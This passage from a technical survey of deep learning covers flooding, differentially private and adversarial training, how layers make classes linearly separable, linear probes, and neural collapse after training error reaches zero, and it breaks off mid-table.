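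A variant called iFlood avoids this by applying the flood level to each example separately. *AdaFlood* (2023) gives each example its own level. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss on an easy example approached zero, while the losses on a hard example and a mislabeled one stayed higher. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) adapts flooding to classes of unequal size. Holland and Nakatani point out in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* that choosing the level remains difficult and usually requires validation data.

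### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Removing an example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. The usual method, DP-SGD, scales down each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length and adds random noise to every step. Unlike minibatch noise, this noise does not vanish when the model fits the training data exactly, so it keeps pushing the weights away from a minimum.

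The differential privacy guarantee rules out a perfect fit to random labels. With K classes, a model trained without a given example predicts that example's random label with probability 1/K. Including the example in training raises this probability to at most e^ε/K + δ. For ten classes, ε = 1 and negligible δ, the expected training accuracy is therefore at most 27%. Applying the same argument to wrong predictions shows that the expected error rate is at least 0.9e^(−ε), which at ε = 8 is about 15 mistakes on 50,000 random labels. These bounds don't apply to labels that follow a pattern, because a model may predict an example's label correctly without having seen the example.

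In *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026), ordinary stochastic gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy within a few passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed near 60%. DP-SGD slowed improvement on the training data much more than on the test data. Benchmark results are only indirect evidence about training error because they usually measure accuracy on test images. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports 47.9% for a smaller residual network on ImageNet at ε = 10, compared with 75% without privacy.

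### Adversarial training

Adversarial training asks a network to classify correctly every input within a small distance of each training example. At each step, an attack searches the ball of inputs around an example for the one with the highest loss, and the network trains on the result. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero if balls with different labels don't overlap. If two of them do, the network would have to assign both labels to the same input, so the loss cannot fall below some positive value.

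Fitting a ball around each training example can take a much larger network than fitting the examples alone. Let ρ be the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between examples with different labels, so balls with different labels don't overlap when ρ is below 1. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, prove that some data sets require a first hidden layer of at least ρ² min(n − 1, d) units for n examples in d dimensions.

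To see why, suppose the origin has one label and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes have the other. A first layer with m < d units cannot detect changes along at least d − m independent directions. The squared distances of the d points from the subspace spanned by these directions add up to at most m, so at least one point lies within √(m/d) of it. If √(m/d) is less than ρ, the ball around that point contains an input that the first layer cannot distinguish from the origin, although the two need different labels. The width m must therefore be at least ρ²d, which is 768 units for images with 3,072 pixel values and ρ = ½. Separating only the points themselves takes a single unit that adds up the coordinates.

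For very small balls, with ρ up to 1/(5n√d), Kim and colleagues show that about √n parameters are still enough, up to logarithmic factors. Their upper bound on the number of parameters needed rises to about n when ρ is 1/(5√d) and to about nd² as ρ approaches 1. For large balls, this bound is still far above their lower bound.

Real networks can come close to a full fit. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. With true labels, accuracy on clean and attacked training images was almost 100%. They measured accuracy on attacked images with a ten-step attack, which does not prove that the network was correct for every allowed change to every training image.

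With random labels, the standard adversarial training method, PGD-AT, failed to converge, but a variant, TRADES, again reached nearly 100% training accuracy. TRADES adds a penalty for outputs that change under attack to the ordinary loss on clean images, and it fitted the clean images first. PGD-AT also converged when Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss. The network therefore had enough capacity, and the initial failure came from unstable gradients.

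### Training accuracy on ImageNet

Many papers on image models do not report training accuracy. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) measures it for twelve pretrained networks on the ImageNet training set. It uses clean images, resized and cropped at the centre, although all twelve networks were trained on augmented ones. The last column below gives the smallest average cross-entropy possible at each error rate, since the cross-entropy on a misclassified image is at least log 2.

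| Network | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Clean training loss at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-101 | 96.3% | 78.8% | 0.026 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 0.031 |
| MobileNet v3 large | 92.9% | 74.1% | 0.049 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 90.6% | 77.7% | 0.065 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.0% | 77.4% | 0.069 |
| AlexNet | 73.2% | 56.6% | 0.19 |

Even the best of these networks misclassified about 47,000 training images, despite having roughly 100 parameters per image. Rohlfs infers from such errors that the networks' VC dimension is below the number of training images. This does not follow, because regularised training can leave errors even when other weights would fit every image.

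In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, regularisation considerably lowered an Inception network's training accuracy on the true ImageNet labels. Training accuracy was 99.53% without regularisation, 92.33% with augmentation alone, 90.60% with weight decay alone and 92.18% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout together. Test accuracy rose from 59.80% without regularisation to 77.84% with all three. If training accuracy with augmentation was measured on augmented images, accuracy on clean ones was probably higher.

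The networks that Rohlfs tested date from 2020 or earlier, and many recipes for vision transformers now change the training targets more. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) trains a vision transformer with label smoothing of 0.1, mixup at α = 0.8 and CutMix at α = 1. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels by area. The recipe in *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) adds weight decay, more random image changes and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. One setting in *TreemapMix* (2026) applies either mixup or CutMix, with equal probability, to every training image.

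Combining that setting with label smoothing of 0.1 on 1,000 classes gives a minimum loss of about 1.45 nats on the augmented images. A network that reached this minimum and also matched the smoothed targets on the clean training images would classify them all correctly, with an ordinary cross-entropy of only 0.105 nats.

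## How successive layers make classes linearly separable

A network with zero training error has linearly separable last-layer features. When no linear classifier fits the raw inputs, as with the pixels of MNIST, the layers in between must create this separability. A single layer with random weights can do this if it is wide enough, but in trained networks several layers usually contribute.

### XOR in numbers

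XOR is the standard example of classes that are not linearly separable. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label +1, and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the label −1. For any linear score w · x + b, the scores of the two points in each class add up to 2b, because the two points sum to zero. A linear classifier that fit the data would need 2b to be positive for one class and negative for the other, which is impossible.

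Adding a linear layer cannot make classes linearly separable if they weren't already, because a linear classifier applied to its output is still a linear function of the input. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear layer leaves separability unchanged if it never sends two inputs to the same output. A nonlinear activation alone can also fail. For example, squaring both coordinates of the XOR points (±1, ±1) sends all four to (1, 1).

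A linear map followed by an activation does work. Take the hidden units max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and max(−x₁ − x₂, 0):

| Input | Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the two units minus 1 has the correct sign on every point.

Random weights can also work. A unit that squares its input computes (w · x)² = w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂ on these points, and x₁x₂ equals the label. One such unit therefore separates the classes whenever both weights are nonzero.

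### Wide random layers

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that a wide enough layer of random ReLU units will, with high probability, make any two bounded classes linearly separable if they are at least a distance δ apart.

For N points, the proof orders them from farthest from the origin to nearest. For each point, it requires a hidden unit that is positive there and zero on every opposite-class point later in the list. It then sets the output weights in reverse order, giving each weight the sign of its point's class and making it large enough to outweigh the units whose weights are already set. Weights set afterwards cannot undo the correct classification, because their units are zero on opposite-class points later in the list. For infinite classes, the proof covers the classes with small balls and treats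 the balls much like points.

A random unit suits a given point with probability at least p, so about log(N/η)/p units are enough to succeed with probability 1 − η. If the data lie in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, the weight vectors have length 1 and the biases are uniform between −R and R, then

p = (δ²/8R²)^d / (8(d − 1)).

For 100 points with δ = R and a 1% chance of failure, this requires about 75,000 units in three dimensions and 7 × 10¹¹ in ten dimensions.

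A second bound by Ghosal and colleagues replaces d in the exponent with a quantity that grows with the squared Gaussian width of the data. The Gaussian width of a set is the average, over random normal vectors g, of the largest value of g · x for any point x in the set. It is small for data that extend in only a few directions. For a full ball of radius 1 it is about √d, so the bound is again exponential in d. Dirksen and colleagues had earlier proved separation with two random layers, where the bound on the number of neurons in the second layer was also exponential.

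*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) covers classes made up of finitely many convex pieces, which may be unbounded. Under a further condition on the directions between opposite pieces, two random layers suffice, with widths that grow at most linearly with the dimension if the other geometric parameters stay fixed. But the bound on the second layer's width is exponential in the number of pieces in one of the classes, so complicated shapes can still call for a very wide layer.

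In experiments with four flat discs arranged in an XOR pattern in 1,024 dimensions, layers of 16 and 24 units separated the classes in at least 95% of 200 trials. This held for discs of both 31 and 511 dimensions, as long as the higher-dimensional discs were thinner and the Gaussian width stayed about the same. For discs of 127 dimensions, increasing the squared Gaussian width from 0.05 to 3 raised the selected layer widths from 8 and 12 units to 56 and 256.

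Random layers can fail to separate unbounded classes that a small designed network separates. Suppose one class fills the strip |x₂| ≤ ½ and the other fills the strips 1 ≤ |x₂| ≤ 2, all for x₁ ≥ 0. Two ReLU units can compute |x₂|, and a threshold of ¾ then separates the classes. But Liu and Yang prove that, with probability one, a finite random ReLU network of any depth fails to make them linearly separable. The line where a random unit switches on is almost never parallel to the strips, so when x₁ is large enough, no unit switches anywhere in |x₂| ≤ 2 and the network there is a linear map plus a constant. For large t, the features of (t, 0) therefore lie exactly halfway between those of (t, 1) and (t, −1). No linear classifier can separate the classes, because the midpoint belongs to the first class and both endpoints belong to the second.

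### Two subspaces and a layer of finite width

In Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, the classes have a structure that makes the required width much smaller. Each class fills a subspace of r dimensions, and the two subspaces meet only at the origin. XOR is a special case, since its points lie on the lines t(1, 1) and t(1, −1). Two squaring units with weights (2, 1) and (1, −2) separate these lines completely:

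| Point | (2x₁ + x₂)² | (x₁ − 2x₂)² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(1, 1) | 9t² | t² | 8t² |
| t(1, −1) | t² | 9t² | −8t² |

The difference has the right sign for every t except zero, where the lines meet. All points on a line have features in the same proportion, so checking one point per line is enough.

In r dimensions, write a point of the first subspace as a combination of r perpendicular unit vectors with coefficients α. A linear score of the squared features is then

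Σ v_n (w_n · x)² = α · Mα,

where M is an r × r matrix that depends on the weights. The score is positive for every nonzero α exactly when all r eigenvalues of M are positive. The second subspace has its own matrix, whose eigenvalues must all be negative. Infinitely many conditions thus reduce to the signs of 2r eigenvalues.

Xu and colleagues draw the w_n at random and set v_n to +1 if w_n has a longer projection onto the first subspace than onto the second, and to −1 otherwise. On average this gives all the eigenvalues the right sign. With enough units, the random deviations from the average are too small to change any of them. A width of order

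r³ log(r/η) / sin²θ

is sufficient for success with probability 1 − η, where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. When θ is small, the subspaces have nearly a direction in common, and a random vector's two projections differ less.

The number of examples does not appear in this formula. With N examples and η = 1/N, the layer has on the order of d r³ log(Nr) weights, which is less than N when N is large enough, so a network with fewer parameters than examples can fit them all. This is consistent with the capacity theorems, which concern arbitrary labels. Here the subspace determines the label, so a hyperplane that separates the two subspaces also fits any further examples drawn from them.

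Xu and colleagues infer that a linear classifier trained on these features will also classify new points from the same subspaces perfectly. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because it proves only that a perfect separator exists, and training on a small sample may find a different classifier that fits only the sample. In their simulations, with 5,000 training points per class, test accuracy reached 100% once the layer was wide enough.

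For K classes, the theorem replaces r with (K − 1)r, so with ten classes of dimension 10, the cubed term alone is 729,000. On 10,000 real images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), linear classifiers reached nearly 100% training accuracy with only 2,048 to 4,096 random features. This is weak evidence of subspace structure, because random labels might have been almost as easy to fit. With 4,096 features there are 2.4 images per feature, and by the threshold of Candès and Sur, a linear classifier on normally distributed features can separate a randomly chosen tenth of the examples from the rest at up to about 3.9 examples per feature.

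### Linear probes

Researchers find where a trained network separates its classes by freezing the network and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the features of one layer at a time. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method. Fitting a probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so bad local minima cannot distort the comparison between layers.

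In a small convolutional network for MNIST, the test error of the probes fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training, and the first ReLU accounted for most of the improvement. In a trained ResNet-50, a residual network for ImageNet, the error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth. The probes used one averaged value per channel:

| After block | Features | Probe error |
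|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% |
| 3 | 256 | 88% |
| 7 | 512 | 76% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell even where the number of features stayed the same, from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, so the larger number of features available to later probes does not explain the whole drop. Later layers put information about the label into a form that a linear classifier can use. They cannot add information about the label, since they are computed entirely from earlier layers. Alain and Bengio point out that minimizing the training loss requires linear separability only at the last layer, so separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

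### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured separation without fitting a classifier. Let S_w be the average covariance of the features around their class means, and S_b the covariance of the class means themselves. Their measure, which they call separation fuzziness, is

D = trace(S_w S_b⁺),

where S_b⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S_b only in the directions in which the class means differ. D is small when each class is tightly packed compared with the distances between classes. On the training data of many trained networks, the value after l layers is approximately

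D_l = ρ^l D_0,

with the same factor ρ for every layer. A 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST with Adam had ρ = 0.818, so D halved every 3.45 layers and fell by a factor of about 45 over 19 layers. The pattern appears late. Early in training the lower layers reduce D faster, and in another experiment with 20 layers the constant rate emerged only after about 100 passes through the data.

The equal rate does not always hold, and Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) call it "brittle" in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*. They measured a similar variance ratio on MNIST and found that strongly nonlinear networks trained with little noise separate the classes mostly in their deep layers. Noise from dropout, small batches, high learning rates or corrupted data shifts the separation towards the shallow layers. Between these extremes, the layers contributed equally and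 test accuracy was highest.

D is also not a test of linear separability. Suppose two classes have 1,000 points each on a line, the first at +1 and the second at −1, except that one point of the first class also lies at −1. D is only 0.002, but no classifier can label every point correctly. Now let one class consist of (10, 11) and (−10, −9) and the other of (10, 9) and (−10, −11). D is 100, yet the line x₂ = x₁ separates the classes. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which tracks a related score through language models, likewise warns that the score need not rise with linear separability.

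### Separability that levels off midway

Probe accuracy often stops improving well before the last layer. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2023) recorded the first layer at which a probe reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Data | 95% reached at layer | 98% reached at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
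| VGG | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

They call the remaining layers the tunnel. Adding layers to a fully connected network made the tunnel longer, but it still started at the fourth layer. Inside the tunnel, the features of each class moved closer together, and the features overall came to vary in only about as many directions as there were classes, a change related to neural collapse. These results are compatible with He and Su's findings, because D can keep falling after accuracy has levelled off.

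*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) reports the same levelling off in training accuracy. Replacing the deeper nonlinear layers with linear ones produced the same compression without hurting training performance. Linear layers cannot create separability, so the earlier layers must already have provided nearly all of it.

The compression makes the features less useful for other tasks. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100, the probes were usually most accurate on the last layer before the tunnel.

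### Transformers

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these patterns in transformers, with more than 144,000 probes. The vision experiments probed 15 pretrained models on 18 image data sets, at eight positions inside each block of layers. The block's output, the usual choice, was the best position in only 5.9% of the 270 combinations of model and data set, while activations inside the block's feedforward part were best in 64.8%. In the four models with 307 million parameters, the best position beat the final block's output by an average of 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points. For language models, a fixed position at 60% of the depth captured 86% of the possible gain on average.

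These gains are upper bounds, because Odonnat and colleagues picked each best position by its test accuracy. The feedforward activations also usually have more dimensions than the block's output, which may help the probe. The probes mostly tested labels the models had not been trained on. The advantage over the final output was larger on data sets that were harder for the models. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes the weakness of the final layers to the mismatch between the pretraining data and the new task, which is consistent with the tunnel results.

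In language models, a newly trained linear classifier can often separate classes at much earlier layers than the model's own output layer can. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) probed hidden states on three text classification tasks. Probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, but the hidden states aligned with the output weights of the correct answers only in the last layers. *CLUE* (2025) compared successful and failed reasoning attempts and found that they overlapped in shallow layers, began to separate in the middle layers and formed distinct clusters by the end. Because this comparison used two-dimensional projections, the two groups could be linearly separable in the full space even where they appeared to overlap.

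Most of these studies report accuracy, which can be high without exact separability. Wei and colleagues instead search for a hyperplane that has all of a given class on one side, and count the examples of other classes on that same side. If the count is zero, the class is linearly separable from the rest. Failing to find such a hyperplane does not prove inseparability, since the search may have missed one. In vision transformers, these separating hyperplanes appeared earlier for features taken after the GELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, than for features taken before it.

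### Training features, test features and early layers

A linear classifier that separates the training features may still fail on new examples. The CIFAR-10 networks that fitted random labels had linearly separable training features, but their test accuracy was at chance.

"Test features are separable" can mean that a new linear classifier fitted to the test examples classifies them all correctly, which may happen merely because there are fewer examples than feature dimensions. It can also mean, more strongly, that a classifier fitted to the training features classifies the test examples correctly. A probe's test accuracy measures how close the features come to this.

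A network can reach zero training error even if the classes are not linearly separable at an early layer. In XOR, for example, the classes become separable only after the hidden layer. A linear probe on an early layer can also reach 98% of the network's final accuracy without the classes being separable there. If the final training accuracy is 100%, that probe still misclassifies 1,000 of 50,000 training images.

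An early layer may also be separable simply because it has more features than there are training images. Alain and Bengio note that the first layers of Inception v3 have a few million features each, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. A probe with that many features could fit random labels, so we could learn nothing about the network from its training accuracy. They recommend using a random subset of the features or averaging the features over image positions, and they prefer validation results to training results.

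The number of examples matters as much as the number of features. By Cover's count, a perfect fit to 50,000 examples by a probe with 2,048 features is strong evidence that the labels depend on the features, but a perfect fit to 2,000 examples is no evidence of this. Too few examples can also make the classes at a layer look less separable than they are, because the probe may find a separator that fits its own sample but fails on test examples, even if a better one exists.

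Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels shows how much of its training accuracy comes from dimension alone. Probing a network with random weights shows how much comes from the architecture. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used the second control when probing a vision transformer for the distance of objects in a scene. The average error was 0.0875 at the best layer of the trained network and about 0.107 with random weights. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters did slightly worse on test data, at 0.092, probably because it overfitted.

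## What happens to the features after training error reaches zero

Once the training error reaches zero, the last-layer features are linearly separable, but further training still changes them. It usually leads to neural collapse, in which the features of each class draw together until they nearly coincide and the class means spread out evenly.

### The terminal phase of training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, define the terminal phase as starting at the epoch when training error first reaches zero. After that, the error stays close to zero while training continues to reduce the loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the same phase as the regime in which the training loss has reached zero, which for cross-entropy has to mean close to zero.

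*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that the features show signs of collapse before the terminal phase begins at zero training error, and that these signs strengthen gradually afterwards.

### Four properties of collapsed features

Let μ_k be the mean feature vector of class k over the training set, μ_G the average of the K class means, and m_k = μ_k − μ_G the centred class mean. Neural collapse consists of four properties, which training approaches but need not reach:

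- **NC1, variability collapse.** Every training example in class k has the feature vector φ(x) = μ_k.
- **NC2, evenly spread means.** The centred means m_k all have the same length, and any two of them have the cosine −1/(K − 1).
- **NC3, self-duality.** The weight vectors of the linear head are proportional to the centred means, w_k = c·m_k, with the same c for every class.
- **NC4, nearest class mean.** The class with the highest logit is the class whose mean μ_k is closest to the feature vector.

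The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame. If the centred means are scaled to length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the inner product of any one of them with their sum is 1 + (K − 1)c. The sum is zero because the means are centred, so c = −1/(K − 1). No K vectors of length 1 can have every pair farther apart than this. The squared length of their sum is K plus the sum of the cosines over all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1).

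With two classes the centred means point in opposite directions. With three they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, for example at

m_1 = (1, 0), m_2 = (−½, √3/2), m_3 = (−½, −√3/2).

The angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for 1,000, so with many classes the means are almost perpendicular.

If the three means above are centred at the origin and each class k has weights w_k = ⅔m_k and a bias of ⅓, an example of class 1 has the logits ⅔·(1, −½, −½) + ⅓ = (1, 0, 0), which are exactly the targets for squared loss. Collapsed features are therefore strongly linearly separable. Ordinary linear separability requires much less than collapse. The three points on a line from the first section are linearly separable, but their centred means are −1, 0 and 1, which do not all have the same length.

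NC4 follows from the other properties when the means are centred at the origin and the biases are equal. The squared distance from a feature vector h to μ_k is ‖h‖² − 2h·μ_k + ‖μ_k‖². Only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the nearest mean has the largest h·μ_k and therefore the largest logit.

### The original measurements

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet. Within each data set, every class had the same number of training examples.

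For NC1 they measured trace(S_w S_b⁺)/K, which is He and Su's separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes. This measure is relative, so it can fall even while all the features grow. For NC2 they tracked how much the lengths of the centred means varied and how far the cosines were from −1/(K − 1). For NC3 they compared the weight matrix with the matrix of centred means after scaling both to the same size, and for NC4 they counted how often the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule. Across the architectures and data sets, these measures moved towards collapse as training continued.

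A low value on one measure does not imply low values on the others. For example, *CÆNL* (2026) points out that a ratio of within-class to between-class spread contains no information about angles or the alignment of the head.

### The unconstrained features model

Most explanations of collapse leave out every layer of the network except the last. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, treat each training example's feature vector as a free variable and optimise it together with the last layer. The justification is that an overparameterised network can give distinct training inputs almost any features.

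Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise the cross-entropy in this model with a penalty on the features as well as the weights:

training loss + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²,

where H contains all the feature vectors. They also allow biases, which the following argument leaves out.

For a fixed head, each feature vector h appears only in its own example's loss and in the penalty (λ_H/2)‖h‖². Their sum is strictly convex in h, so it has a single minimiser, which depends only on the label. All examples of a class therefore have the same optimal feature vector h_k, as NC1 requires.

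For the angles, consider the logit gaps (w_k − w_j)·h_k. Because the loss is convex in the gaps, it is at least log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)), where g is the average gap, with equality only if all the gaps are the same. The average gap is

g = Σ w_k · (h_k − h̄)/(K − 1),

where h̄ is the mean of the h_k. For fixed ‖W‖ and ‖H‖, this is largest when h̄ = 0 and every w_k equals c·h_k for the same positive c, which is NC3. The gap between classes k and j is then c(‖h_k‖² − h_j·h_k). For it to be the same in both directions, h_k and h_j must have equal lengths, and for it to be the same for all pairs, all the angles must be equal. This is NC2.

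The angles between feature vectors can greatly affect the loss. Suppose there are three classes, each with a feature vector of length 1 and a weight vector of length 5 pointing in the same direction. If the classes are 120 degrees apart, the correct class's score exceeds each of the other scores by 7.5, and the loss is 0.0011. If the vectors point at 0, 90 and 180 degrees instead, every example is still classified correctly, but the loss is 0.0090, about eight times as high.

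Zhu and colleagues prove that with balanced classes and at least K feature dimensions, every global minimum has this form. With more than K dimensions, there are no other local minima, and at every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction. Weight decay fixes the size of the arrangement and keeps the loss above zero, but if it is too strong, the size is zero.

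Without a penalty, minimising the loss does not guarantee collapse. In the squared-loss version by Mixon and colleagues, features of the same class can differ in any direction that the head ignores and still give zero loss. They therefore studied the path that gradient descent takes with very small steps from a start near zero. In a simplified system that holds while the weights are small, the part of the solution in which features align with their class's weight vector grows exponentially, while the rest stays bounded. They proved that training converges to collapse if it starts exactly in the aligned state and the initial weight matrix has rank at least K − 1. For other starts, their evidence is a simulation with three classes of three examples each, in which training ended closer to collapse when it started closer to zero.

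To check the model against real networks, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS (which uses approximate curvature). All three optimisers led to collapse, which Zhu and colleagues called independent of the algorithm. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) disputes that independence.

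If the final head is known in advance up to rotation, there is little need to train it. Zhu and colleagues fixed it as a simplex frame from the start and got the same accuracy as with a trained head. Reducing the feature dimension to K also left accuracy about the same and removed about 21% of the ResNet-18's parameters.

### Proofs for actual networks

The unconstrained model contains no inputs, so it makes the same prediction for photographs, noise and random labels. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) regard this as the model's major drawback. In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, they prove NC1 for networks trained end to end by gradient descent with squared loss and weight decay. Their proof requires the network to end in at least two linear layers and to have at least as many units in its first layer as there are training examples.

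The proof uses the last two weight matrices, W_L and W_{L−1}. When the network nearly interpolates, its outputs are almost identical within each class, so any variation within a class in the last-layer features must lie in directions that W_L maps to zero. Weight decay removes this variation by balancing the two layers. For very small steps and decay strength λ, the difference between W_LᵀW_L and W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ shrinks like e^(−2λt). Once these products are equal, W_{L−1} produces no output in the directions that W_L maps to zero.

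NC2 and NC3 need a further condition, such as the network being close to the global minimum, or nearly fitting the data while remaining stable at a large learning rate. More linear layers then bring the class means closer to perpendicular. For example, if perfectly balanced linear layers together stretch some directions ten times as much as others, the ratio for the last layer alone is at most 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, with two linear layers, and at most 1.26 with ten. The guarantee for gradient descent also requires an unusual initialization, with a small second layer and large weights elsewhere.

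Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove neural collapse without requiring weight decay or great width. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained on cross-entropy with infinitely small steps from small, balanced weights. They make the strong assumption that the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that two inputs have a positive inner product if they share a label and a negative one otherwise. XOR violates this because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) share a label but have a negative inner product. Data that satisfy the assumption are already linearly separable, since adding up the inputs of each class gives weight vectors that classify everything correctly.

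Early in training, the hidden units align with individual classes, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, gradient descent tends to increase the margin, which aligns the features within each class. This is weaker than NC1 because features of the same class end up pointing in the same direction but can differ in length. The class means are perpendicular because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. If the means also have equal lengths, subtracting their average restores the simplex frame. For three classes with means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the centred means are (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) and its permutations, and the cosine between any two is −½.

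For deeper architectures, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves that the best weights produce neural collapse, but not that training finds those weights. According to *CÆNL*, the collapse at these optima is approximate and becomes closer to exact with depth. The same group earlier found that in an unconstrained model with several layers, lower-rank solutions can achieve lower loss than solutions that collapse fully in every layer.

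Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate how fast NC1 develops from layer to layer. Their theory gives the weights a normal prior and computes the most probable similarities between examples at each layer, given the labels. In a deep linear network, every layer reduces the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by the same factor, as in He and Su's measurements. For L layers of large width N, the ratio after the last layer divided by the ratio at the input is

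exp(−W₀(μτe^(Kτ))), with τ = L/N,

where μ depends on the data and the prior, and W₀(z) is the number w that satisfies we^w = z. Only the ratio of depth to width matters. For five classes and μ = 20, the formula gives 46% for 16 layers of 256 units and also for 32 layers of 512.

The law assumes that the similarity of two different inputs depends only on whether they share a class. This symmetry makes NC2 and NC3 hold from the start, so the law covers only NC1. In networks trained with noisy gradient descent on sampled data, the decrease was slower in the first layers and then followed the predicted factor.

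### Where collapse is partial or absent

Many networks finish training before their features collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) trained fully connected networks of many widths and depths on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, for 80 epochs. NC1 was still above 1 in most of them, although the pattern of positive and negative activations already distinguished the classes. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues more generally that inspection of deep networks' features does not support full collapse.

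**Imbalanced classes.** When some classes are much rarer than others, the even arrangement breaks down. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe minority collapse, in which the features of rare classes gather near the origin and their weight vectors become constant. It sets in sharply below a critical share of the data. A toy model has a similar threshold. Suppose a class makes up a share p of the data and has one weight w and one feature h, with the cost

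p log(1 + e^(−wh)) + λ(w² + h²)/2.

The penalty is at least λwh, while the first term falls by at most pwh/2. If p is below 2λ, increasing w and h from zero adds more to the penalty than it takes off the first term, so the minimum is at w = h = 0. In experiments on a sequence of tasks, Lanzillotta and colleagues restored the even arrangement by representing old and new classes equally in each batch.

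**Noisy labels.** Wrong labels do not prevent neural collapse if the network can fit them. Zhu and colleagues replaced all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and found that wider networks fitted more of the labels and collapsed more strongly. The features then cluster by random label. Exact collapse is impossible only when identical inputs have different labels, because one feature vector cannot equal two different class means.

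**More classes than dimensions.** K vectors in a simplex frame span K − 1 dimensions, so a plane can hold three classes but not four. When four directions in a plane are spread as far apart as possible, neighboring directions are perpendicular and the other pairs are opposite. Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not apply in such cases, which arise in recommendation systems and in language models with large vocabularies. They note that contrastive learning, which treats different versions of one image as a class, still produces features that are close together within each class and spread out across classes.

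**Connections between neurons.** In *Topological Neural Collapse* (November 2026), Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto reported the opposite trend. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on squared loss, then computed the correlations between all pairs of units separately for each class. To measure variability within a class, they randomly split its examples in half and compared the strongest correlations in each half.

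| Data set | NC1 measure, before and after training | Growth in variability of the correlations | Last-layer units inactive for an average class |
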